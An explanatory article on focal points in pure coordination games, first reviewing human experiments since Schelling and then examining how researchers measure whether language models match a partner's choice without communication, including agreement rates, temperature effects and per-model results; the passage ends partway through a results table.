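# Focal points and tacit coordination in language models: matching a partner's choice without communication

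## Pure coordination games and focal points

In a pure coordination game, all players get the same reward if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The players cannot talk to each other first, and their interests never conflict because every match is worth the same. For example, two strangers in separate rooms each write down a whole number from 1 to 100, and each gets £10 if the numbers match and nothing if they differ.

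People do much better than chance at pure coordination games because some answers stand out and each player can expect the other to notice them. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called the choice players converge on a focal point. Economists have run experiments on focal points with human players for decades, and since late 2025 researchers have also tested language models in the same games. One complication, which rarely arises with human strangers, is that two copies of the same model may give the same answer without either trying to match the other.

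### What standard game theory leaves open

When the players choose from only three numbers, a small table can show the whole game. Each cell lists the first player's reward, then the second's, with the prize counted as 1.

| | Second writes 1 | Second writes 2 | Second writes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First writes 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First writes 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First writes 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

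The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Both players writing 1 is an equilibrium, because switching alone would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0. The same is true of both writing 2 or both writing 3. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) count n such equilibria in a game with n options, and the players are indifferent between them. The game with 100 numbers therefore has 100 equally good solutions, and the payoffs give no reason to aim for any particular one.

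Classical game theory also assumes that the names of the options make no difference. Ballestero and colleagues call a strategy neutral if it stays the same when the options are relabelled. A neutral strategy cannot favour the number 1, because relabelling the options would make it favour a different number. The only neutral strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for every option. With n options, a player who does this matches with probability 1/n whatever the partner does. No other strategy can guarantee more, since every choice has a 1/n chance of matching a partner who also chooses at random. The chance of matching is therefore 50 per cent for heads or tails and 1 per cent for the numbers from 1 to 100.

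Real players do better because they can read the labels, which are the only thing that distinguishes the options and which the theory leaves out. Schelling did not think that more theory of the same kind would fill the gap. Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* has as its epigraph Schelling's remark that nobody can work out without evidence what understandings players will reach, any more than they can prove by formal deduction that a joke is funny.

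### Schelling's questions and the first controlled test

Schelling's evidence was informal. He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth of Grand Central Terminal. A bar or a library would have worked as well, but the station was a traditional meeting place. When people had to name heads or tails and match a partner's choice, most said heads. In a question closer to bargaining, two people each write down a claim on $100 and get what they claimed only if the claims total $100 or less; 36 of 40 people wrote $50.

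Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned this into a controlled experiment by adding a comparison group and asking both groups the same open questions, such as "name any flower". According to the instructions reproduced in Geurts (2015), *Common salience*, the first group could answer however they wished. The experimenters told each member of the second group that they had a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and that they should try to give the same answer as that partner. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the attempt to match.

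| Question | Most common answers, free choice | Most common answers, trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8.0%), 1990 and 2000 (6.8% each) | 1990 (61.1%), 2000 (11.1%) |
| Any flower | Rose (35.2%), daffodil (13.6%) | Rose (66.7%), daisy (13.3%) |
| Any colour | Blue (38.6%), red (33.0%) | Red (58.9%), blue (27.8%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11.4%), 2 (10.2%), 10 (5.7%), 1 (4.5%) | 1 (40.0%), 7 (14.4%), 10 (13.3%) |

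Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, reports that 88 people asked to name a day of the year chose 75 different dates when nothing depended on matching. Christmas was the most popular, at 6 per cent. Among people trying to match, 44 per cent chose Christmas. In other matching tasks, 87 per cent chose heads over tails and 50 per cent chose John as a boy's name.

The rose result is the least informative because roses were already the favourite in the free group, so people could have matched quite often without trying. The number result is much harder to explain this way. Hardly anyone in the free group wrote 1, yet 40 per cent of the matchers did. The shares in the table imply that two matchers drawn at random wrote the same number a little more than one time in five, even though they had infinitely many to choose from.

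That last fact is hard to reconcile with 1/n, which falls as the number of options grows. *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2017) tested this directly with 100 students at the University of East Anglia. The students tried to match in 16 categories, half of them as open questions ("choose the same colour as the other person") and half with a list of five options. The open questions produced significantly more matching in six categories, though four of those differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The list did clearly better only for metals, where two students had a 57 per cent chance of agreeing with a list and 24 per cent without. For sports, the chance was 65 per cent with a list and 85 per cent without. The experimenters' best explanation is that people use different rules for what stands out in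 open questions and in lists. The focal point can also change. These students most often chose 1 when they could name any positive number, but 10 when the list was 10, 1, 7, 5 and 2.

### Three kinds of salience

Salience is how much an option stands out to a player, and Mehta and colleagues distinguished several ways it can lead to a match. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind first when nothing depends on matching. It has secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the partner's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it stands out as the answer to the problem of matching itself, whether or not it would come to anyone's mind first.

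*Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) separates three kinds of salience with a choice between Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and the Chinese city of Tianjin. A player who admires Washington would pick him if choosing freely, so Washington has primary salience for that player. The same player may suspect that most people would think of Lincoln first, which gives Lincoln secondary salience. A player looking for an answer both people could settle on will notice that Tianjin is the most obviously unique option, since the other two are American presidents.

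Students in San Diego gave answers that fit this description. When they chose freely, 42 per cent took Lincoln, 31 per cent Washington and 27 per cent Tianjin. When asked to guess what another person had chosen, 49 per cent said Lincoln. When asked to find the option that differed from the others, 80 per cent said Tianjin.

Schelling salience goes with the view that a coordination game is a problem with a unique and conspicuous solution. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) attribute this view to Schelling in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*. If it is right, people deciding together should do better than individuals, as they often do with puzzles. In Sitzia and Zheng's experiment, pairs who decided together did choose the salient option more often than individuals did, at least when all matches paid the same.

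### Two theories of how people get there

It is hard to explain why choosing what stands out is reasonable. Geurts summarises an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Even if an option stands out to both players and both know this, that gives neither a reason to choose it. Each player has good reason to choose it only if they expect the other to, and the other player is in the same position, so the regress never ends. Geurts replies that people's rationality has limits, and that a sensible player takes the partner's limits into account.

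Cognitive hierarchy theory makes that reply precise. On this view players respond to a guess about what less reflective players would choose, and the chain of guesses has a bottom:

1. A level-0 player does not think about the partner at all and takes whatever has primary salience.
2. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0, and so chooses the option that level-0 players pick most often.
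3. A level-2 player expects some mixture of levels 0 and 1, and chooses the best reply to that mixture. Higher levels continue in the same way. (In a close relative of the theory, level-k, each player expects only the level just below.)

In many games, the number of levels of reasoning players use matters a great deal. Camerer reports that most people look one or two steps ahead in games built to measure this. In a pure coordination game, the number of levels has little visible effect on players' answers. If level-0 players favour Lincoln, level-1 and level-2 players both answer Lincoln. The theory does predict that people trying to match a partner will give the same answer they would give if asked to guess the partner's free choice.

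The results for numbers and colours are hard to explain if people match by picking what they expect others to choose freely. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the most common free choices were 7 and blue, but people trying to match most often chose 1 and red. The matchers may have guessed wrongly about what others would freely write, which a comparison of these two groups alone cannot rule out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to make that guess. When the options were Tianjin and two obscure presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 46 per cent guessed that another person had picked Tianjin, but 64 per cent chose it when trying to match. Some of them seem to have chosen Tianjin for a reason unrelated to what people like to pick.

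Team reasoning supplies such a reason. The players ask "what should we do?" and follow the rule that would work best if both followed it. A team reasoner asked for a positive integer would reject "write your favourite", because the players' favourites may differ, and "write the largest", because there is no largest. "Write the smallest" gives both players the same answer, 1. Team reasoning avoids Gilbert's regress because no step requires a belief about what a thoughtless partner would do. (Whether it is rational for an individual to reason as a team member is a separate dispute.) Team reasoning predicts that players will pick an option that is unique under some rule, even an option that nobody would choose for its own sake.

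A rule for choosing the same option has to be one that both players can see. Sitzia and Zheng retell an example from the economist Michael Bacharach in which two players must mark the same wooden block out of 20. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow, and one of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain that shows on close inspection. Everybody sees the colours, but if both players choose a red block, they have only an even chance of matching. The wavy block is unique, but either player may miss the grain.

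Suppose each player independently notices the wavy grain with probability p. If players pick the wavy block when they notice it and one of the two red blocks at random otherwise, they match when both notice, or when neither does and they happen to pick the same red block. The probability of matching is p² + (1 − p)²/2. This exceeds the one half they would get by always picking a red block only when p is above two thirds, so a team should use a less obvious focal point only if most people would spot it.

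Gneezy and Rottenstreich's main result counts against team reasoning as a general account of what people do. They offered students $5 for a match and had them shuffle the options on cards, so that nobody could coordinate on their order. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, 92 per cent of students could pick out Shanghai as the different one, but only 38 per cent chose it when trying to match, and overall they matched no more often than chance. With Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, the shares were 80 and 22 per cent. Most students could identify the option that team reasoning recommends when told to look for it, but did not choose it to match a partner when the other two options were famous names.

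The experimenters conclude that people reason as a team when none of the options is famous, and rely on what others are likely to think of when some are. In earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, Dutch students apparently reasoned as a team, while English students relied on what others were likely to think of. Both theories probably describe ways people really reason, but neither probably predicts reliably which one they will use.

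### Unequal prizes, where focal points fail

In every game so far, except the division of $100, each match paid both players the same. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, describes what happens when the two payoffs differ slightly. In one of its games, two players each choose between going to the Sears Tower in Chicago and the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each gets $100 if they meet at either building. In the unequal version, meeting at the Sears Tower pays the first player $100 and the second $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building pays the reverse.

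Salient labels often led players to coordinate when payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when payoffs were even slightly unequal. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, point out that in the most extreme cases a payoff difference of two per cent pushed coordination below what random choice would have produced. This can happen because players fail to coordinate if both choose the option that pays them more, or if both choose the one that pays the other more. Sitzia and Zheng note that people frequently deferred to the other player when the difference was small, but overwhelmingly chose their own larger prize when it was large.

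Later experiments have mostly confirmed that unequal payoffs weaken focal points. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal. Isoni and colleagues suspected that laboratory games exaggerate the problem by stating everyone's payoffs exactly. When they hid the amounts, the cues helped more, though still less than in games without any conflict of interest.

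Focal points persist to some extent when players' interests conflict. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three possible matches. Two of them paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, with the favoured player reversed between them. When the third match paid 9 to each, 69 per cent of players chose it. When it paid 9 to one and 8 to the other, only 5.6 per cent did.

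The success of focal points is specific to pure coordination games. Once one match gives a player a higher payoff than another match does, the game becomes a form of bargaining, and we can infer little about it from human or machine results in pure coordination games.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and then draws one. When researchers have a model play a coordination game, the prompt describes the rules and the reward, and the model's output contains its choice. Usually the reward is only described in the prompt, and no money is paid.

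Ballestero and colleagues formally define such a player as a function that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over the available actions. The definition does not specify how the probabilities arise, so it covers both a model that assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the number 7 and a person who always writes 7 for luck.

An instance is one run of a model, with its own prompt and no memory shared with other runs. Two instances of the same model are like the two strangers in separate rooms in that neither can see what the other writes, but the same program computes both answers.

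Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, partly determines how much the two answers can differ. At a high temperature, the model more often picks less probable tokens. At the lowest setting, it always picks the most probable token, so runs of the same prompt are nearly identical.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. In a coordination game, a model may mention its partner, list candidate answers and argue for one of them. Experimenters can read this reasoning as well as the model's choices, though it may not be a faithful account of how the model arrived at its answer.

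Models from different companies also have much in common, because developers train them on huge collections of text that overlap heavily. Ballestero and colleagues add that the models share many design features, and that in some applications the agents on both sides run on the same model with minimal changes. The shared text contains many of the associations that make a focal point, such as roses as the standard flower and Grand Central as the place to meet in New York. It very probably includes Schelling's book and the experiments that followed it. Training on similar text can lead two models to favor similar answers, which produces matches even without any reasoning about a partner. At the lowest temperature, for example, two instances of one model will name the same flower whether or not the prompt mentions a partner.

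## How matching is measured

A single pair of players either matches or does not, which tells us little about how good a group is at matching. Experimenters therefore collect answers from a whole group and calculate the probability that two members drawn at random gave the same one. This is the agreement rate. Many papers call it the coordination index, but Ballestero and colleagues avoid that name because they also use the number in divergence games, where players are rewarded for choosing differently and a high value means failure.

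### The agreement rate

Suppose N players answer a question and nₖ of them choose option k. The first player drawn chose option k with probability nₖ/N. That leaves N − 1 players, of whom nₖ − 1 chose the same option. Multiplying the two fractions gives the chance that both players chose option k, and adding up over all the options (the sign Σ) gives the agreement rate A:

A = Σ (nₖ / N) × (nₖ − 1) / (N − 1)

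For example, 50 players choose among five options:

| Option | Players who chose it, n | n × (n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 870 |
| Second | 10 | 90 |
| Third | 5 | 20 |
| Fourth | 3 | 6 |
| Fifth | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 988 |

There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to draw one player and then another, and 988 of them give a match. The agreement rate is 988/2,450, or about 0.40. The most popular option accounts for 870 of the 988 matches.

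The formula subtracts 1 so that players aren't counted as matching themselves. This hardly matters for the 50 players in the example, who would score 1,038/2,500, or about 0.42, without the subtraction. But it matters a lot for small groups, since five players who all gave different answers would score 0.2 without it, although no two of them matched.

The agreement rate between two groups is simpler, because nobody belongs to both. If aₖ of the N₁ players in one group and bₖ of the N₂ players in the other choose option k, the rate is:

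A₁₂ = Σ (aₖ / N₁) × (bₖ / N₂)

Suppose a second group of 50 makes the same choices as the first, except that 10 players choose the first option and 30 the second. Two players from the same group match at a rate of 0.40, but two players from different groups match at a rate of 638/2,500, or about 0.26. If each group consists of instances of a different model, the first formula measures self-agreement and the second measures cross-model agreement.

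Counting a model's answers only estimates its underlying probabilities. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games against copies of themselves. Instead of counting answers, they asked each copy to state a probability for every action and computed the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. This removes sampling noise, but a model may not choose actions at the rates it states.

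### Allowing for the number of options

A short list makes accidental matches more likely. The normalised coordination index (NCI) allows for this by multiplying the agreement rate by m, the number of options:

NCI = m × A

Random choice gives an average agreement rate of 1/m, and so an NCI of about 1. In the worked example, the NCI is 5 × 0.403, or about 2.0, so the players match about twice as often as they would by choosing at random. The NCI can fall slightly below 1. For example, if 10 of the 50 players chose each option, the agreement rate would be 0.18 and the NCI 0.92.

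The NCI is highest when everyone gives the same answer. The agreement rate is then 1, and the NCI equals m. Perfect play therefore scores 2 on heads or tails and 5 on a list of five, which makes scores from lists of different length hard to compare. These three results all have an NCI of 2.0:

| Result for 50 players | Options | Agreement rate | NCI | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
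| All choose heads | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 100% |
| The worked example | 5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Seven choose the same number, three pairs share a number, 37 match nobody | 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1% |

The last column is (A − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). Sinishaw and colleagues' score would reduce to this in a pure coordination game, since it is 0 at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy and 1 at the best joint outcome. The NCI shows how many times better than chance a group did, and the other scale shows how much room for improvement is left, so neither is the single correct scale.

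*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports the NCI for more than 20 models because its questions list the possible answers. An open question such as "name a positive number" has no fixed number of answers to use as m, so Ballestero and colleagues report plain agreement rates.

### Why each question needs three versions

An agreement rate of 0.40 does not show that anyone tried to match. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning, using three versions of each question. In the pick version players choose freely, in the guess version they predict a partner's choice, and in the coordinate version they try to match the partner. Aharon and colleagues put the same questions to language models. Three comparisons are useful:

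- If coordinate has a higher agreement rate than pick, the attempt to match made a difference. The comparison leaves open whether players relied on what a partner would think of first (secondary salience) or on what solves the matching problem (Schelling salience).
- If guesses agree with each other more than free choices do, players share a view of what is popular. Whether the view is correct is a separate matter, which the agreement rate between the guess group and the pick group can settle.
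- If coordinate and guess give different answers, players are doing something other than predicting a free choice, which counts against cognitive hierarchy theory.

The second and third comparisons need the guess version, which Ballestero and colleagues left out. They therefore say their experiment was not designed to tell the two kinds of salience apart.

Comparing only the agreement rates can miss a model's response to the task, so the answers themselves have to be compared too. Suppose every run of a model writes 7 when picking and 1 when coordinating. The agreement rate is 1 both times, so the difference is zero, although the model changed its answer in response to the task. A model that already gives nearly the same answer every time also has little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, scored 0.92 in both of Ballestero and colleagues' treatments.

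The versions also have to differ only in the task. Ballestero and colleagues' coordination prompt includes the sentence "Think thoroughly before you answer", and their picking prompt does not. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 4,017 sentences of reasoning in the coordination runs and none in the picking runs. Some of the gap between the two treatments could therefore come from the extra thinking rather than the reward for matching.

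Aharon and colleagues' prompts have a different problem. The guess prompt pairs the model with another language model and has it guess the other's choice, but doesn't specify whether the other is choosing freely or also guessing. A model that assumes its partner is also guessing is in effect playing the coordination game.

Some tests have no baseline. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, five models from different companies answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave the same answer. A commenter objected that the matches looked like shared bias rather than mutual reasoning. The experimenter replied that the models discussed what others would choose in their written reasoning, but agreed that a version without the scoring rule would be a useful baseline.

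### A model that never varies matches its copy

Two copies of a model given the same prompt at the lowest temperature match on almost any question, so a perfect score in that setting is not evidence that the model reasons about its partner.

Intermediate temperatures cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model at temperature 1 names three flowers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If each name is a single token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step), lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Self-agreement rises to 0.65, even though the model treats its partner no differently.

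Ballestero and colleagues ran each model at its default or recommended temperature, which was 1 for eight of their models and 0.5 for the other eight, so rankings of models by self-agreement partly reflect temperature. Comparing picking with coordinating within one model is much safer because the temperature is the same in both. Ballestero and colleagues also paired different models and repeated the experiment at the extreme temperatures, where models still matched more often than people. Sinishaw and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for nearly all their two-player games, with independent random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) for the two copies.

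### Lists invite choice by position

Language models tend to favour options early in a list. When Aharon and colleagues asked models to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they almost always chose the first option. If two copies of a model see the list in the same order, this tendency gives them a near-perfect matching score.

Shuffling the list is the standard remedy, but its effect depends on how often the experimenter shuffles. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 30 times under each of three random orders, 90 runs in all. If a program always takes the first of five options, two runs from the same order always match, and two runs from different orders match one time in five on average. Of the 8,010 possible draws of two runs, 2,610 come from the same order, and the other 5,400 add 1,080 matches on average. If all 90 runs are scored together, the program's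 expected agreement rate is 0.46 and its expected NCI is 2.3, slightly above the 2.18 that the students in Nottingham averaged when they tried to match. The program would score 5 with no shuffling and about 1 with a separate shuffle for every run.

Sinishaw and colleagues rotate the labels of the actions and then rotate the answers back before scoring, so that a model that always answers A is not credited with finding the same action every time. They also report how much a game's score varies across rotations, as a measure of label bias. Rotation works fully only if the two copies in a game see different rotations, since copies that see the same one can still match by both choosing the first action. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues did shuffle the options separately for each of their human players.

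### Open questions need rules for what counts as the same answer

Ballestero and colleagues used open questions so that the order of options could not matter, but this means someone has to decide when two answers are the same. Suppose 30 of 50 players write "sofa" and 20 write "couch". The agreement rate is 0.51 if these count as different answers and 1 if they count as the same. If a of N players give one answer and b give another, merging the two answers always adds 2ab/(N(N − 1)) to the rate, so more generous rules for merging give higher scores.

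Hargreaves Heap and colleagues asked for one-word answers and merged only a few pairs, such as soccer with football and underground with tube. They did not base payment on the open questions, because players might have disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a match.

Ballestero and colleagues went further, removing accents and capital letters, correcting spelling by hand, and using OpenAI's GPT-5 to merge plurals with singulars, adjectives with nouns, and alternative names for the same thing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers some support for using a model this way, since it found that recent models are very good at judging whether a free-form answer matches a reference answer. But sorting hundreds of answers into groups without a reference is a somewhat different task. Ballestero and colleagues also did the sorting separately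 for people and for models, so the comparison between them would be slightly off if the merging was more generous for one than for the other.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?* required answers to match exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation. Two models tried to reproduce the same joke of over 400 characters and scored zero because their versions differed slightly. The wine Romanée-Conti appears in the results with a garbled accent, which could have spoiled a match. The prompt warned the models that exact formatting counted, so choosing a short answer was part of the game. In total, the models scored 644 of a possible 1,500 points, an agreement rate of 0.43 between models, which looser rules could only have raised.

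About 4 per cent of replies in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment did not follow the required format. They used another model to interpret these and excluded the roughly 2 per cent that remained unclear. The excluded share was 9 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning. In a real game an unreadable reply is a failed match. Counting it as one would multiply that model's agreement rate by about 0.91², or 0.83, because both replies must be readable.

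### Pooling models and averaging them give different numbers

Suppose one model always names the rose and another always names the tulip. Each has a self-agreement of 1, so their average self-agreement is 1. If an experimenter pools 50 answers from each, the agreement rate across all pairs of the 100 answers is 4,900/9,900, or about 0.49.

With k models and the same large number of runs from each, the pooled rate is close to 1/k times the average self-agreement plus (1 − 1/k) times the average cross-model agreement, so self-agreement counts for less as more models are pooled. In Ballestero and colleagues' coordination treatment, average self-agreement was 72 per cent and average cross-model agreement was 53 per cent. They report the two figures separately. Pooling all 16 models would have given about 54 per cent.

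Aharon and colleagues pool the answers of three Llama models (from Meta) into one set and those of two Qwen models (from Alibaba) into another, then compute the NCI for each set and average over questions. Their score for Llama therefore combines how well each model matches itself with how well the three match each other. Pooling makes the score more comparable to the human score in one respect, because a human group also consists of different players, who each answer once.

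### Repeated runs are not independent people

Fifty people answering a question differ in background and experience, whereas fifty runs of a model on the same prompt are draws from one probability distribution. Sampling error is easy to estimate in both cases. In the worked example, the approximate 95 per cent range for the agreement rate is 0.28 to 0.53. With people drawn at random, this range applies to the population they came from, but with repeated runs of a model it applies only to that model and prompt. Thousands more runs would show nothing about other models.

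Ballestero and colleagues collected 28,800 replies in their main experiment, but from only 16 models. When they estimate how information about the partner changes agreement, they cluster the errors by model, so they do not treat results from the same model as independent. The number of independent players is probably below 16, because three of the models they list under DeepSeek are versions of Llama or Qwen, and the sample also includes other models from those two families.

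Larger groups usually produce more distinct answers, so the count of distinct answers uses 50 human replies drawn at random per treatment, to match the 50 runs of each model. The agreement rate does not need this adjustment because its expected value does not depend on group size.

To make the runs more like people, they also drew 50 of their human participants at random and gave each run the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of them, keeping the same 50 personas for every question. This moved the models' answers closer to the human ones without changing the main results. However, a persona includes only a few facts about a person, and the same model still fills in the rest.

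## Coordinating or merely answering alike

Two runs of a model that both name the rose have matched, but perhaps only because the model nearly always names the rose. The main sceptical argument about language models in matching games starts from this possibility:

1. Developers train their models on much the same text.
2. The models therefore give similar answers even when nothing depends on matching.
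3. Two similar answers match without either model taking its partner into account.
4. A high match rate therefore does not show that models coordinate.

A commenter used this argument to object that the matches in *Can LLMs Coordinate?* were only shared bias. The experimenter had expected the models to do well for nearly the same reasons, because they had presumably learned from much of the same data and finding a common answer is close to predicting the next piece of text.

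The argument is sound, but the commenter went further and concluded that the matches were not real coordination. That conclusion also assumes that the models would have given the same answers whether or not matching was rewarded. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment tests that assumption.

### Similar text and similar answers

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether models track human legal judgments, gives the usual reasons to expect models to be alike. Many developers probably draw on overlapping collections of web pages, especially those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. Their models also share a basic architecture, the training objective of predicting the next token, and similar methods of fine-tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

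How much each of these contributes is unclear. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that the models repeated themselves and each other, sometimes sharing long phrases. They could not establish why, because developers keep the details of training private, but they suggested shared data pipelines and synthetic data (text written by other models) as possible causes. Sinishaw and colleagues found that size did not predict success among their open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and they suggest that training data or fine-tuning matters more. This is fairly weak evidence, since it rules out size without separating the effects of training data and fine-tuning.

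The claim that models answer alike without being asked to is better supported. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' responses to creative prompts were much more similar to each other than people's were, even after controlling for model family.

Two models can be similar and still fail to match. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of similarity. They scaled each measure so that 1 means two different models are as alike as two runs of one model, and 0 means no more alike than two randomly chosen responses. Different models scored 0.91 on overall meaning but only 0.34 on a measure of shared word sequences. Two models that both write about spring flowers are similar in overall meaning, but they fail to match if one names the tulip and the other the daffodil.

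Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Model-specific habits appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example answers. If short answers follow the same pattern, shared text will explain less of the matching between different models over time.

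The sceptic's first step matters only when the two players are different models, because copies of one model would answer alike even if no other developer had trained on any of the same data.

### The same questions with and without a reward

Ballestero and colleagues asked people and models to name a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. In the picking treatment, subjects only had to give a valid answer. In the coordination treatment, they had to give the same answer as a randomly chosen partner of their own kind. A third treatment rewarded different answers.

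The 301 people, all in the United States, took part through the recruitment site Prolific on 24 November 2025. Each was in only one treatment; 105 picked freely and 99 tried to match a partner. Everyone received $1 and could earn another. In the picking treatment, people with valid answers had a 50 per cent chance of earning the extra dollar. In the coordination treatment, they earned it if their partner gave the same answer to one question drawn at random. Participants had to pass a comprehension quiz, and the survey blocked copying and pasting to make it harder to consult a chatbot.

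The 16 models came from seven developers. Each model answered each question 50 times per treatment, for a total of 600 replies per model and treatment. The models received no payment, but the prompt mentioned an unspecified reward. The runs date from November 2025, and newer versions have since replaced even the strongest models in the sample, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

For the city question, the picking prompt asks the model to name any city in the world and specifies the format of the answer. The coordination prompt differs in these ways:

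- It tells the model that another language model is choosing a city at the same time.
- It offers a reward only if the two names are the same, and nothing if they differ.
- It tells the model to think thoroughly before answering.

Ballestero and colleagues write that the treatments differ only in strategic incentives. This is more accurate for the human participants, whose instructions never asked for extra thought, than for the models.

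The third treatment partly makes up for this. Its prompt has the same partner and instruction to think as the coordination prompt, but it rewards different names instead of matching ones. Models' self-agreement was 27 per cent under this prompt, against 72 per cent when matching was rewarded, so the difference must come from the reward rule. The comparison does not show how much of the rise from picking to coordination comes from that rule and how much from the extra thinking.

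### Most of the matching needs no partner

| | People | Models, each with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when picking freely | 14% | 58% |
| Agreement when matching pays | 31% | 72% |
| Difference in percentage points | 17 | 14 |

Two runs of the picking prompt, which mentions no partner, give the same answer 58 per cent of the time. The models' default answers alone could therefore have produced about four-fifths of their 72 per cent match rate in the matching game. For people, the share is a little under half.

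Defaults also account for the models' lead over people. The lead is 44 points when both pick freely and 41 when they are rewarded for matching, so the reward did not widen it. Aharon and colleagues similarly found that, with listed options, the models' advantage was largest when they chose freely and narrowed when they had to match. In the picking treatment, all 16 of Ballestero and colleagues' models agreed with themselves more often than people agreed with each other. The lowest rate was 0.27, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

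Whether people or models responded more to the reward depends on how the response is measured. People gained more points and more than doubled their rate, but models gained a larger share of the points available to them, a third of 42 compared with a fifth of 86 for people. Pairs of different models also rose from 37 to 53 per cent, so the increase does not depend on the two players being the same program.

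### What the averages hide

The average rise of 14 points combines very different results:

| Model | Picking freely | Trying to match | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.37 | 0.74 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.35 | 0.66 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.37 | 0.65 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | +0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.57 | 0.77 | +0.20 |
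| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.27 | 0.39 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.79 | −0.10 |

When matching was rewarded, models with strong defaults gained little. The eight that already agreed with themselves more than 60 per cent of the time rose by 5 points on average, while the five below 50 per cent rose by 27. Of the 16 models, 14 ended up between 0.65 and 0.85, wherever they had started.

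Gemma 3 27B's high starting point probably does not fully explain its flat result, because its self-agreement was 0.93 even when the prompt rewarded different answers. On this measure, it seems not to have responded to incentives.

The three models whose agreement fell, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4, also wrote little or no reasoning when picking freely and much more when matching was rewarded. Each run samples its reasoning separately, so two runs can settle on different candidates before they answer. That may be why Claude 4 Sonnet did worse when asked to match, and it would also fit Ballestero and colleagues' finding that reasoning models agreed with themselves less than other models did in the picking treatment. More reasoning does not always lower agreement, though, since Llama 3.3 also went from no written reasoning to nearly 2,000 sentences and its agreement rose by 13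 points.

The questions differ as much as the models do. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares of the five most common answers, pooled over all 16 models. Leaving out the less common answers makes the values slightly too low, and pooling the models means the values mostly reflect pairs of different models.

| Question | Most common answer, picking | Most common answer, matching | Pooled agreement, picking | Pooled agreement, matching |
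|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37.2%) | 1 (78.8%) | 0.26 | 0.64 |
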